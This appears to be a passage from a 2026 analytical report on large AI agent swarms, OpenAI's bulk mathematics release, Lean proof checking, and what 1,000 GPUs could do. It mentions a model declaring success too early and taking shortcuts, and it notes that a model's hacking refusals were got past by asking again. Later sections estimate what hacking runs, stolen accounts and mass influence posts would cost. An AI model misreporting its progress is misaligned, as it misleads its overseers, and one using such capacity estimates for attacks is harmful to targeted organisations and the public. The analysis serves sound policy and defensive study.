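That later article, *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026), describes a much cleaner experiment. Cursor gave its old and new systems the same models and time to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program. The agents had the 835-page manual but no source code, tests or internet access. According to The Decoder, the new system passed 73% to 85% of a hidden test suite after four hours, depending on the models. It beat the old one in every configuration. With the model Grok 4.5, the old system got so out of control that Cursor paused it before its second hour.

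Better coordination can produce a large gain without a better model or more time. In some runs, Cursor used an expensive model for planning and a cheap one for the rest of the work. Quality was similar with every mix of models, but the cost varied greatly.

Smaller teams can also waste tokens. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of various sizes developed applications, and each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. Above that size, total token use grew faster than the number of agents.

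### Training a model to lead a team

Carlini and Lin designed their teams' working methods by hand. The Chinese company Moonshot AI instead trained its model Kimi K2.5 to decide when and how to divide a task. The company's *Kimi K2.5* announcement says a main agent can direct up to 100 subagents, and its *Agent Swarm Capabilities* gives the limit as 300 for the next version, K2.6.

The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes training only the main agent while the subagents' weights stayed fixed. Training all the agents together would have been unstable because a wrong final answer does not show which agent made the mistake.

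Training had to prevent two problems. In "serial collapse", the main agent does everything itself. Moonshot therefore rewarded it for starting subagents, but this could lead to "spurious parallelism", in which it starts many subagents with no useful work to do. To discourage that, Moonshot also rewarded finished subtasks. It gradually reduced both rewards to zero, so that only the quality of the final result counted.

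Moonshot measures time in critical steps, which are the main agent's steps plus those of the slowest subagent at each stage. Suppose the main agent takes one step and then starts three subagents, which take 5, 8 and 20 steps. The total is 34 steps, but only 21 are critical. Splitting the 20-step job into two 10-step jobs would reduce the critical steps to 11, whereas splitting either of the others would save no time.

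In large searches, K2.6's swarm needed 3 to 4.5 times fewer critical steps than a single agent. A swarm can also find more. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, K2.5 scored 60.6 with one agent and 78.4 with a swarm, according to Moonshot's figures in Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself*. The swarm probably used more tokens in total, so the gain may not come from teamwork alone.

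### Teams of 1,000 and 10,000 agents

Mathematical proofs suit large teams because a computer can check each part separately. In September 2026, Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Dozens of agents had written it in 11 days under a researcher's direction, using about 6 billion output tokens. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents, one of them leading, then reproduced the result in 28.7 hours, with a third of the tokens and no researcher directing them. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes through an ordinary database.

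The second team finished about nine times as fast, but it had a newer model and a head start. It received 60 statements to prove on the way to the theorem, along with 47 smaller results that the first team had already proved. Its size may therefore account for much less than the ninefold gain.

Many of the 1,000 agents may have been waiting much of the time. If the first team had 50 agents, each agent wrote about 450,000 tokens an hour, compared with 70,000 for each agent in the larger team. Some of that difference could come from a more concise model, since the new proof was a seventh as long.

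The largest documented team of autumn 2026 was ten times bigger. OpenAI ran 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The agents solved it and then spent another 17 hours formally verifying the result, according to Cole's *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (2026). The computing cost millions of dollars (ClawBeat, *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem*, 2026).

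People set the goals and changed the direction of the work once. Otherwise, the agents organised themselves and sent 2.7 million messages, according to ClawBeat's *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026). That is an average of 270 messages per agent, or about three an hour. The team had nearly 50 million possible pairs of agents, so most pairs cannot have messaged each other directly.

How much the agents did by themselves is disputed. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) reports that researchers at New York University and Anthropic accused OpenAI of using leaked details of their work. If the agents started from someone else's key idea, their success is weaker evidence of what a large team of agents can discover.

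Smaller teams of agents are becoming an ordinary product. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes a feature that splits a task among several agents. The agents share a message board, and a verifier checks their work.

### Teams and single agents under controlled conditions

Successful projects are weak evidence of how often teams help. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. In one kind, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the others, they reported to a coordinator, debated each other, or did both. The researchers used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, kept the tools and instructions the same throughout, and tried to give teams and single agents the same amount of computation.

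| Tasks | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Software repairs | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

On the sixth set, command-line tasks, separate agents did about as well as one agent, and a coordinated team did worse. Averaged over all the teams and tasks, performance was 0.3% lower than with one agent.

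The best team did 81% better than the single agent in financial analysis. One agent could read a company's official filings while another followed the news and a third looked at its operations. In the Minecraft tasks, where each action depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted it. A team gave one agent the recipe, a second the inventory and a third the crafting, although only the third had useful work to do.

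Teams also tended to do worse when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because there was less to gain and coordination still added overhead. This was the most reliable of the study's general findings. It correctly predicted the direction of the result in 94% of cases in the two sets of tasks added in 2026.

Mistakes spread most in teams whose agents worked separately, because nobody compared their answers. Kim and colleagues estimate that these teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. These figures measure extra work caused by coordination failures, not wrong answers. Teams of separate agents failed 63% of the time and single agents 53%, so the teams failed only about 1.2 times as often.

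A coordinator can catch mistakes before they reach the final answer. Agents working alone left out an important fact in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with about 8% for coordinated teams. But misunderstandings and conflicts between agents rose from 1.8% of cases with a simple coordinator to 12.4% when the agents also talked to each other.

The study may overstate these drawbacks for large projects. Each attempt had an average of only 4,800 tokens for reasoning, or 1,200 per agent in a team of four, whereas a session in the compiler project produced about 70,000. Messages between agents can easily use up such a small budget. The software results are also imprecise because each combination of model and team attempted only 20 tasks.

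### Better results or only faster ones

Some of the apparent advantage of teams comes from using more tokens. In Anthropic's 2025 *How we built our multi agent research system*, a team led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent on an internal test. One task was to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, a list of large US companies. The team found them by dividing the search among its agents, while the single agent searched slowly and failed.

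On BrowseComp, the number of tokens used alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concluded that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on a problem. But The Decoder reports that switching from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

Kim and colleagues' results support this explanation. On a related web research test, with budgets closer to equal, the best kind of team gained only 9%. Even that may slightly overstate the benefit, because a single agent achieved 1.6 to 5 times as many successes per token as the teams. Such a gap would be unlikely with equal budgets unless the researchers left messages between agents out of the token budget.

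Using 16 agents on the compiler probably only saved time. A single agent could have run the same 2,000 sessions one after another in about 32 weeks instead of two. The tokens would have cost about the same, or a little less without the merge conflicts. Carlini did not try this, but each session started afresh from the shared code and notes, so few sessions needed another one running at the same time.

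A single agent working in one unbroken session is at a disadvantage, because a model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once and a long project fills that space with old details. Lin suspects that Cursor's teams succeed more because each agent sees only what it needs than because the agents work in parallel. Running the parts one after another in separate sessions would give the same benefit.

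Dividing a task can therefore improve the result, as it seems to have done in financial analysis. Running the parts in parallel mainly saves time, but that can make the difference between a practical project and an impractical one. The Navier–Stokes run used 880,000 agent-hours, which would take a single agent about 100 years.

### What changed when earlier attempts had failed

Several of these projects had defeated an earlier model or an earlier team:

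| Project | Earlier result | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Most earlier Opus 4 models barely produced a working compiler, and Opus 4.5's could not compile large real projects | A newer model |
| Web browser | A single Opus 4.5 agent lost track and declared success too early | Newer models from OpenAI, then a team |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Agents lost track of the project | A platform that tracked the unproved parts |
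| SQLite | Cursor's old system struggled | Better coordination, with the same models |

The compiler is the best evidence that a better model was necessary. Carlini used the same project to test each model in the series, although he does not say whether the earlier ones had as many agents or tokens. The browser is harder to interpret because Cursor changed both the model and the scaffold, but Lin found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stayed focused on long tasks, while Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts.

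Better models can also reduce the need for a special scaffold. Anthropic's first Fermat team needed a platform built for formal mathematics, but the second managed with general-purpose tools. For the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI used an unreleased model that it described as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, so the result does not show what 10,000 copies of a weaker model could have done. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large swarms will dramatically increase what AI can do. The compiler supports that doubt when the model's ability is the limit, but the SQLite experiment suggests that some existing models can do much more when better organised.

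## A sweep of 4,000 open mathematics problems

OpenAI put 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. A month later it published the results of a much broader and shallower search, in which an unreleased model worked on about 4,000 open mathematics problems. The release, on 6 October 2026, consisted of 722 manuscripts that solve or make partial progress on 372 of the problems.

### What each result cost

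*New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the number of problems at about 4,000. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly converts this to between 1 million and 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000.

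That average covers only the problems on which the model got somewhere. If each failure cost as much as each success, the yield was:

| Outcome | Problems | Share of 4,000 | Cost per problem with this outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any result | 372 | 9.3% | $1,100 to $11,000 |
| Full solution | About 234 | 5.9% | $1,700 to $17,000 |
| Special cases only | About 100 | 2.5% | $4,000 to $40,000 |

On these assumptions, the whole sweep cost between $400,000 and $4 million, perhaps no more than the Navier–Stokes run alone. At least one result probably took much more computing than assumed, because OpenAI says it did not come from its standard procedure. That result, a 199-page paper, proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8.

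Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate. The number of problems tried does give a rough failure rate. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't tell how often the model revised a typical proof or whether a proof checker gave it feedback.

### Hundreds of results from a 9% hit rate

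The expected number of results is the number of problems multiplied by the average chance of success. At a 9.3% success rate, someone who tried ten problems would have a 38% chance of getting no results. With 4,000 problems, the same rate gives about 372 results, and the total is unlikely to be far from that if the attempts are independent. That was enough for OpenAI because it could accept successes on any of the problems.

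The hit rate from one pass isn't enough to predict how many more results a second would produce. If the model had the same 9.3% chance on every problem, a second pass would produce about 337 more. If it could always make progress on 9.3% of the problems and never on the rest, a second pass would produce none. The actual number is probably in between, because problems vary in difficulty.

Fame was a poor guide to that difficulty. Leech and colleagues report that the results include 90 of the 500 most important open problems, as ranked by AI models. OpenAI's model therefore succeeded on at least 18% of those it tried, compared with about 8% of the others. Famous problems may have more related work to build on, or OpenAI may have used more computing power on them.

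### What a proof checker does

A human referee reads a proof in ordinary mathematical language and judges whether the result is new and interesting. Referees skip steps that look routine and can easily miss a wrong sign in a long calculation. Lean, the proof checker OpenAI used, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the basic rules of logic, but it does not assess whether the result is new, interesting or clearly explained.

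Writing proofs in this form used to be extremely slow. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 work-years. AI can now do much of this translation. In February, OpenAI tried an earlier model on ten research problems and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. By October, it could publish Lean code with about 45% of its papers.

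The papers without Lean code are more likely to contain ordinary mistakes. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated one paper's argument and a construction that two others relied on. None of the three had Lean code. OpenAI also repaired 14 other papers within days, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for advanced mathematics.

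Errors can spread because some of the papers build on others in the release. One paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions, and its proof depends on two other new papers. If each of the three had an independent 5% chance of a serious error, there would be a 14% chance that the main result rests on at least one such error.

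### Proving the wrong statement

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but a person still has to check that this is the intended statement. The Xena project, which teaches mathematicians to use Lean, illustrates this in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) with Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural-looking Lean version is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

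Lean accepts that faulty version as a meaningful statement but would reject any proof of it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a statement mistakenly required n to be both above 5 and below 3, no number would qualify, so the statement would be vacuously true and Lean would accept a trivial proof.

Some statements are short enough to check easily. The one for the zeta function takes nine lines and uses a definition from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts maintain. But a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of additional code, because Mathlib lacks some of the definitions it needs. For the theorem that classifies the basic building blocks of finite symmetry groups, the essential definitions take about 5,600 lines. Xena's author has not met anyone who claims to have checked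 all of them carefully.

Lean code can also prove less than the paper it comes with. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), OpenAI said it had formalised the main results of 300 of the 719 remaining manuscripts. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code and says that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open in algebra since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. By Xena's count, about 250 papers, or 35% of the release, have Lean code that at least states the main result.

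The code must then pass Lean's checks on a computer the reader trusts, which can be difficult for very large proofs. Xena's author could check Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean can also have faults, and in August its developers reported one that affected the core of the checker. Xena's author has no reason to expect OpenAI's proofs to fail these tests, but in November nobody had yet applied them systematically.

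### Old solutions to open problems

A list of open problems contains problems whose solutions its maintainer does not know. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions, and Thomas Bloom maintains a list that tracks their status. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of these problems. Within days, Bloom pointed out that the model had found already published solutions to all ten, according to Mentat's *The redemption proof*. The literature search was useful, but it produced no new mathematics.

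Such mistakes are especially likely when a weak model searches a long list. Suppose 5% of 1,000 problems listed as open have forgotten solutions, and a model finds 80% of those. If it can solve only 1% of the truly open problems, about 40 of its 50 answers will be old. A better model that solves 9% of the truly open problems will find the same 40 old answers, but they will make up only a third of its total. Checking the proofs in Lean doesn't separate old answers from new ones, because both can be valid.

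Single successes are also weak evidence of how often AI solves such problems. In January 2026, the software engineer Neel Somani pasted a problem into ChatGPT and had a full solution 15 minutes later, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems*. Many people were presumably trying the same thing, and those who failed had little reason to announce it.

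In May, an unreleased OpenAI model produced a clearly new result by disproving Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the company as saying it had tested the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", which doesn't give the number of problems needed to calculate a success rate. The change from ten old solutions to one important new one still points to a better model, since trying more problems would not have turned literature searches into discoveries.

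### Breadth and strength since August

Comparing two later releases gives a rough idea of how much breadth added. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from the summer of 2026, presents ten results by an internal version of its Astra model. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI did not say how many problems the model had failed to solve. theHigherGeometer (2026), a pseudonymous Mastodon account, passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems.

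If the rumour is right, the two hit rates can be combined with the two lists:

| | 500 problems | 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Summer hit rate (2%) | 10 results | 80 results |
| October hit rate (9.3%) | 47 results | 372 results |

The longer list alone would have multiplied the results by eight, and the higher hit rate alone by nearly five. Producing hundreds of results required both.

The fivefold rise probably overstates the improvement in the model. OpenAI said nobody had made progress on the main result of the earlier problems for at least ten years, while the October total includes many special cases. The October rate for full solutions alone was 5.9%, about three times the rumoured earlier rate. The lists may also have differed in difficulty. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had previously announced a rate of 45%, so the figure can vary greatly with the choice of problems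 or the definition of success.

### Readers and the limit on submissions

The model's results arrived much faster than people could read them. If an expert needs a working week to check a paper, the 722 manuscripts would take about 14 work-years. The expert might need only a day to check the statement if Lean has already checked the main proof. The 250 or so papers with suitable code would then reduce the total to about ten work-years. Formalising every paper would reduce the time needed to check correctness to about three work-years, but understanding the ideas well enough to use them would take longer.

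In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to find many uses for the new ideas if they come to understand them, and sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central to mathematics. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, saying that mathematicians had not asked for the work. That objection is weak when a proof is correct, but stronger when unpaid experts are left to find the errors, a problem software maintainers also face.

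Poor writing adds to the work. According to a comment quoted by theHigherGeometer, most of the papers, perhaps all, were hard to read even for experts. One reader asked Claude to rewrite a paper and the result was clearer, so OpenAI could have saved readers some effort by using a little more inference. The company has promised better exposition in future and says it will fund workshops and conferences on major results produced by AI.

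OpenAI posted its papers on the software site GitHub rather than arXiv, the server where most mathematicians post papers that journals have not yet reviewed. arXiv was already struggling to handle the number of submissions, and on 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month. The limit came five days before OpenAI's release, although Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) put both in the same headline. One person would need 30 years to submit all 722 manuscripts under that limit.

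The server's announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), calls the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". In October, submissions rose 4.4% to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Doubling in two years means average growth of about 3% a month, so growth did not slow in the first month under the limit, though one month is too little to judge by.

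A limit on submissions per person works best against a few people who each submit dozens of papers. It does little if AI helps many researchers write one more paper each, since 20,000 people could submit 40,000 papers a month without breaking the rule. It also applies equally to careful proofs and thin papers, so moderators still have to read enough of each submission to tell them apart.

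## What a thousand spare GPUs could run

A long list of problems, targets or accounts is useful only to someone with the hardware to work through it. Most AI models run on GPUs, processors that do many calculations at once. Public measurements are now good enough to estimate roughly what 1,000 modern data-centre GPUs could do in a day if they did nothing but run an existing open-weight model.

### From GPUs to tokens

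An agent uses three kinds of token, which take very different amounts of GPU time. At every step, the agent sends the model its whole history again, including the instructions, the files it has read and the results so far. The server has already processed nearly all of this text and can reuse that computation if it kept it in memory. These cached tokens take very little GPU time. New input, such as the result of the latest command, takes more. Output takes the most, because the model generates it one token at a time.

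vLLM (2026), a project that develops free software for running models, reports results from a public benchmark of this kind of work. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology*, the benchmark replays 393 real coding sessions with filler in place of the original text, so it measures speed and not the quality of the answers. The median request had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output, and the server could reuse over 96% of the input. With the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, 12 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs served 256 agents at once and processed 83,000 tokens per GPU per second. For 1,000 GPUs, that makes:

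**1,000 × 83,000 × 86,400 seconds = 7.2 trillion tokens a day**

vLLM does not give the exact mix of tokens, but it does say that an hour of the 12 GPUs' work would have cost $2,926 at the prices of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A mix of 95.5% cached tokens, 4% new input and 0.5% output comes within 2% of that price. On this estimate, the 1,000 GPUs would handle 6.8 trillion cached tokens, 290 billion tokens of new input and 36 billion tokens of output a day.

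DeepSeek served all its users on one day in February 2025 with an average of 1,814 older GPUs, according to its own figures, republished in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. Per 1,000 GPUs, it processed 190 billion cached input tokens, 150 billion new input tokens and 93 billion output tokens. The total is 17 times smaller than the 2026 estimate but the output is 2.6 times larger, so a figure for tokens per day means little without the split between cached input, new input and output.

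### Agents, contracts and posts

AISI's longest attempts at its shorter security tasks used 50 million tokens. These counts probably include cached tokens, because 100 million tokens of Opus 4.6 cost only about $85, far less than the same number of new input tokens would cost. For a contract check, the table assumes an agent run of 5 million tokens with the same mix of cached and uncached tokens. For a social media post, it assumes 2,000 input tokens, none of them cached, and 100 output tokens.

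The agent benchmark would be misleading for posts. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* covers single requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and the best rate for these was 2,742 tokens per GPU per second.

| Work | Cached tokens | New input | Output | Number a day at full load | Number a day at 30% load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long agent run | 47.8 million | 2 million | 250,000 | 143,000 | 43,000 |
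| Contract check | 4.8 million | 200,000 | 25,000 | 1.4 million | 430,000 |
| Short post | 0 | 2,000 | 100 | 113 million | 34 million |

About 21,000 agents could work at once, each spending 3.6 hours on a long run. That is twice as many agents as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes team had, though these would use a much weaker model.

The estimate for the number of posts could be too low. In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), an outside team reproduced DeepSeek's serving system on 96 H100s, an older type of GPU. The team measured reading and writing rates separately, and those rates would allow about 250 million posts a day on 1,000 GPUs.

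Full load is an optimistic assumption for agents because it requires a steady supply of work and engineers who know how to tune the system. One setting that stops long requests from blocking short ones raised vLLM's throughput by up to 93% on the same hardware, so an inexperienced operator could lose half the capacity. The 30% column is a guess at what such an operator might achieve.

The choice of model matters even more:

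| Model | Total weights | Tokens per GPU per second | Agents at once | Long runs a day, full load | Long runs a day, 30% load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 428 billion | 70,000 | 12,000 | 121,000 | 36,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 83,000 | 21,000 | 143,000 | 43,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 11,800 | 3,000 | 20,000 | 6,000 |

Kimi K3 has less than twice as many weights as V4 Pro but completes only a seventh as many runs. MiniMax M3 also completes fewer runs than V4 Pro, even though it has only about a quarter as many weights. The tests used slightly different GPUs and speeds, but the number of runs clearly depends on a model's design as well as its size.

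GPUs also do more total work when each agent runs more slowly, and agents left running overnight don't need the extra speed. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* gives a rate of about 72,000 tokens per GPU per second when each user receives 50 tokens a second, and only 11,000 when each receives 75. Making every agent 50% faster would therefore cut the total work by more than 80%.

### The same work by the token

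Few people need to own GPUs to do this work. The table compares the cost of one 50-million-token run:

| Way of paying | Full load | 30% load |
|---|---|---|
| Owning GB300 GPUs | $0.39 | $1.29 |
| Renting B300 GPUs at the retail price | $0.82 | $2.73 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro by the token, off-peak | $2.87 | $2.87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro by the token, peak hours | $5.73 | $5.73 |
| Claude Opus 5 by the token | $40 | $40 |

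The ownership figure uses vLLM's estimate of $2.31 per GPU-hour, the rental figure uses SemiAnalysis' $4.25, and the DeepSeek rows use the September 2026 prices in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. At 30% load, renting GPUs saves almost nothing over buying tokens off-peak, and buying tokens requires no engineers. Private GPUs mainly suit people who have constant work for them or want to hide what they run.

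Epoch AI found that, across six benchmarks over three years, the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on graduate-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. The fastest declines were the most recent, and Epoch AI is unsure whether they will last.

List prices fall much more slowly. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) estimates that the price of economy models halves every 1.10 years and that of mid-tier models every 1.55 years, so prices fall by factors of about 1.9 and 1.6 per year. The two results are compatible because Du tracks the price of a class of models that keeps improving, while Epoch AI tracks the price of a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI's measure is the relevant one for a task that needs only a fixed level of skill.

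This also bears on Ord's argument that long reasoning makes AI expensive to use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the expense may be temporary, because the cost of a given ability soon drops.

The price of a particular model can still go up. At DeepSeek's earlier prices for V4 Pro, the same long run would have cost $1.26, less than half its cost at the later off-peak prices.

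### Who can get this much computing

A customer could rent 1,000 B300 GPUs for about $102,000 a day at the retail price, or buy tokens instead. DeepSeek allows 500 simultaneous V4 Pro requests per account, so about 43 accounts could keep 21,000 agents busy, for about $410,000 a day off-peak. Few criminals could afford that, but most wouldn't need that much capacity. A thousand long agent runs would cost under $3,000.

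Secrecy is probably a better reason than price for a state to buy GPUs or use a domestic company's. The Chinese group that attacked 30 organisations with Claude left a record on Anthropic's servers, which allowed Anthropic to describe the campaign. Anthropic would have had no such record if the group had run a model on its own machines.

Thieves can use other people's accounts, as the French-speaking activist did for a month, until the victims notice the bill. The full workload of 1,000 GPUs would add $410,000 a day to a single DeepSeek account, which any owner would notice. Spread over 1,000 stolen accounts, it would add $410 a day to each, and some owners might not check until the end of the month.

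Some people who run open-weight models on their own computers leave them open to the internet without a password, so any stranger who finds one can use it. These machines are a poor substitute for a data centre. Kimi K3 is too large even for a server with eight B200 GPUs (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, *AgentX*, 2026), and most exposed machines are likely to be much smaller. But a small model is good enough for short posts. A computer that writes 50 tokens a second could produce about 43,000 posts a day, ignoring the time it spends reading. In two days, it could write nearly all of the 87,000 posts needed to make up 8% of a week's discussion of a politician.

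### How far behind the available models are

People with their own GPUs can run only models whose weights they can get. In a test published in mid-2026, AISI found that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at 6 to 7 months in October 2026, with the Chinese model GLM-5.3 leading the open-weight models.

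The gap in general ability is smaller. Epoch AI estimates that it has averaged four months since January 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which compares models' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, puts GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June 2026, 3.4 months behind. These figures may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models* reports a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for.

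A half-year gap gives defenders some time, but not much. AISI also warns that its result does not predict when open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Open-weight models already have part of that ability. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them.

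Refusals offer little protection in the meantime. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but AISI got it to comply by asking a few more times.

### Shortage now, perhaps a glut later

Computing capacity seems scarce in late 2026. DeepSeek charges double for seven hours every weekday, which suggests its GPUs are fully used at those times. The retail price of a B300 GPU-hour was $3.00 in August, according to SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300*, and $4.25 by the end of September. Part of that increase may come from a change in SemiAnalysis' price categories.

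Memory chips are especially scarce because AI data centres need so many of them. Agents need a lot of memory because servers have to keep their histories ready for reuse. In the tests by Quilici and colleagues, servers with B300 GPUs had room for 43 million tokens of history, compared with 22 million for those with B200 GPUs. A B300 has only 50% more memory, but the model's weights take up the same space on both, so nearly all the extra memory is available for agents' histories.

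An investment bust could reverse the shortage. If AI companies failed or cut their spending, their creditors might rent out GPUs for whatever they could get, though the rent would still have to cover electricity. SemiAnalysis runs its benchmarks on over 1,000 GPUs and similar chips that together draw about 2 megawatts, or roughly 2 kilowatts each. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs 16 cents per GPU-hour, compared with $2.26 for owning a B300. If the B300s were free, a long run could cost about 3 cents, about a fourteenth as much, before paying for staff and buildings.

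Owners would probably sell their older GPUs first, and these are a much worse bargain. An H100 running DeepSeek's R1 peaked at 1,376 tokens a second in SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, while a B300 peaked at 15,868. It would therefore take 11 or 12 H100s to replace one B300. Even if the H100s were free, their electricity would cost $1.84 an hour at 2 kilowatts each, which is close to the full cost of owning a B300. This probably overstates the electricity cost, because an H100 uses less than 2 kilowatts and LMSYS got many more tokens a second from each of its H100s.

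### Large companies have far more

A thousand GPUs is more than half of what DeepSeek used for its whole service in early 2025, but the largest companies train models on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. If the owner of 100,000 similar GPUs used 1% of them to look for flaws, it could do as many runs as the attacker, with a better model and often with access to the source code.

But that owner's computing power protects only the systems it is used to examine. A vast data centre elsewhere did not protect the organisations with weak FortiGate passwords, which they could have fixed without any GPUs.

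### What runs out before the computing does

A thousand GPUs would soon run out of smart contracts to check. The earlier sweep drew on 23,500 actively traded tokens, and 1,000 GPUs could check all of them in about an hour. Cheaper runs would make it worthwhile to check contracts that hold less money. If the open-weight model finds flaws as often as GPT-5 did, checking contracts that hold $100 becomes profitable once a check costs less than 7 cents. A check would cost about 4 cents at full load and 13 cents at 30% load, so checking these contracts would be profitable at full load but not at 30%.

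An influence campaign would run out of accounts. Publishing 113 million posts a day would take 11 million personas, each posting ten times a day. Even at the lower loss rate assumed earlier, their accounts and internet connections would cost over $500 million for six months, compared with about $8 million for owning the GPUs. Getting people's attention would be even harder than getting the accounts.

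Searching for software flaws takes up people's time because they have to review what the model reports. The GPUs could read about 4,700 programs of 10,000 functions each in a day. If the model wrongly flagged one sound function in 100, reviewing a day's reports would take 260,000 hours, or a day's work for over 30,000 people. Automatic crash tests would remove part of that work.

For attacks on whole networks, skill can matter far more than the number of attempts. V4 Pro could make 72,000 attempts a day to take over AISI's simulated company network, at 100 million tokens each, but might never succeed if every attempt stalls at the same step. Kimi K3 could make only 10,000 attempts a day, but it succeeded in one of AISI's ten runs. At that rate, it would take over the network about 1,000 times a day. The rate is very uncertain, but Kimi K3 is clearly the better choice here.

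Computing power is the main limit when a task is hard, a program can check the answer and there is always more worth trying. Suppose there are 500 such tasks, each try takes a long agent run, and the unsolved share falls slowly with repeated tries, as is typical, roughly following a power law with an exponent of 0.35. Even if only the unsolved tasks were retried, 1,000 GPUs at full load would take a week to cut the unsolved share from 10% to 5%. Reaching 2.5% would take almost four more weeks, and 1.25% another three months. AI developers generating training data, mathematicians looking for formal proofs and people writing exploits would gain the most from cheap GPUs because they all have work of this kind.

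## Rules that count training and miss running

Governments that want extra safeguards for the most powerful AI models have to decide which models qualify, preferably before anyone uses them. The main test in current law is training compute, measured in arithmetic operations. Developers can estimate it in advance, and a high threshold spares most of them the extra duties. But the count is the same whether customers run ten copies of the finished model or ten million.

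### The EU's threshold

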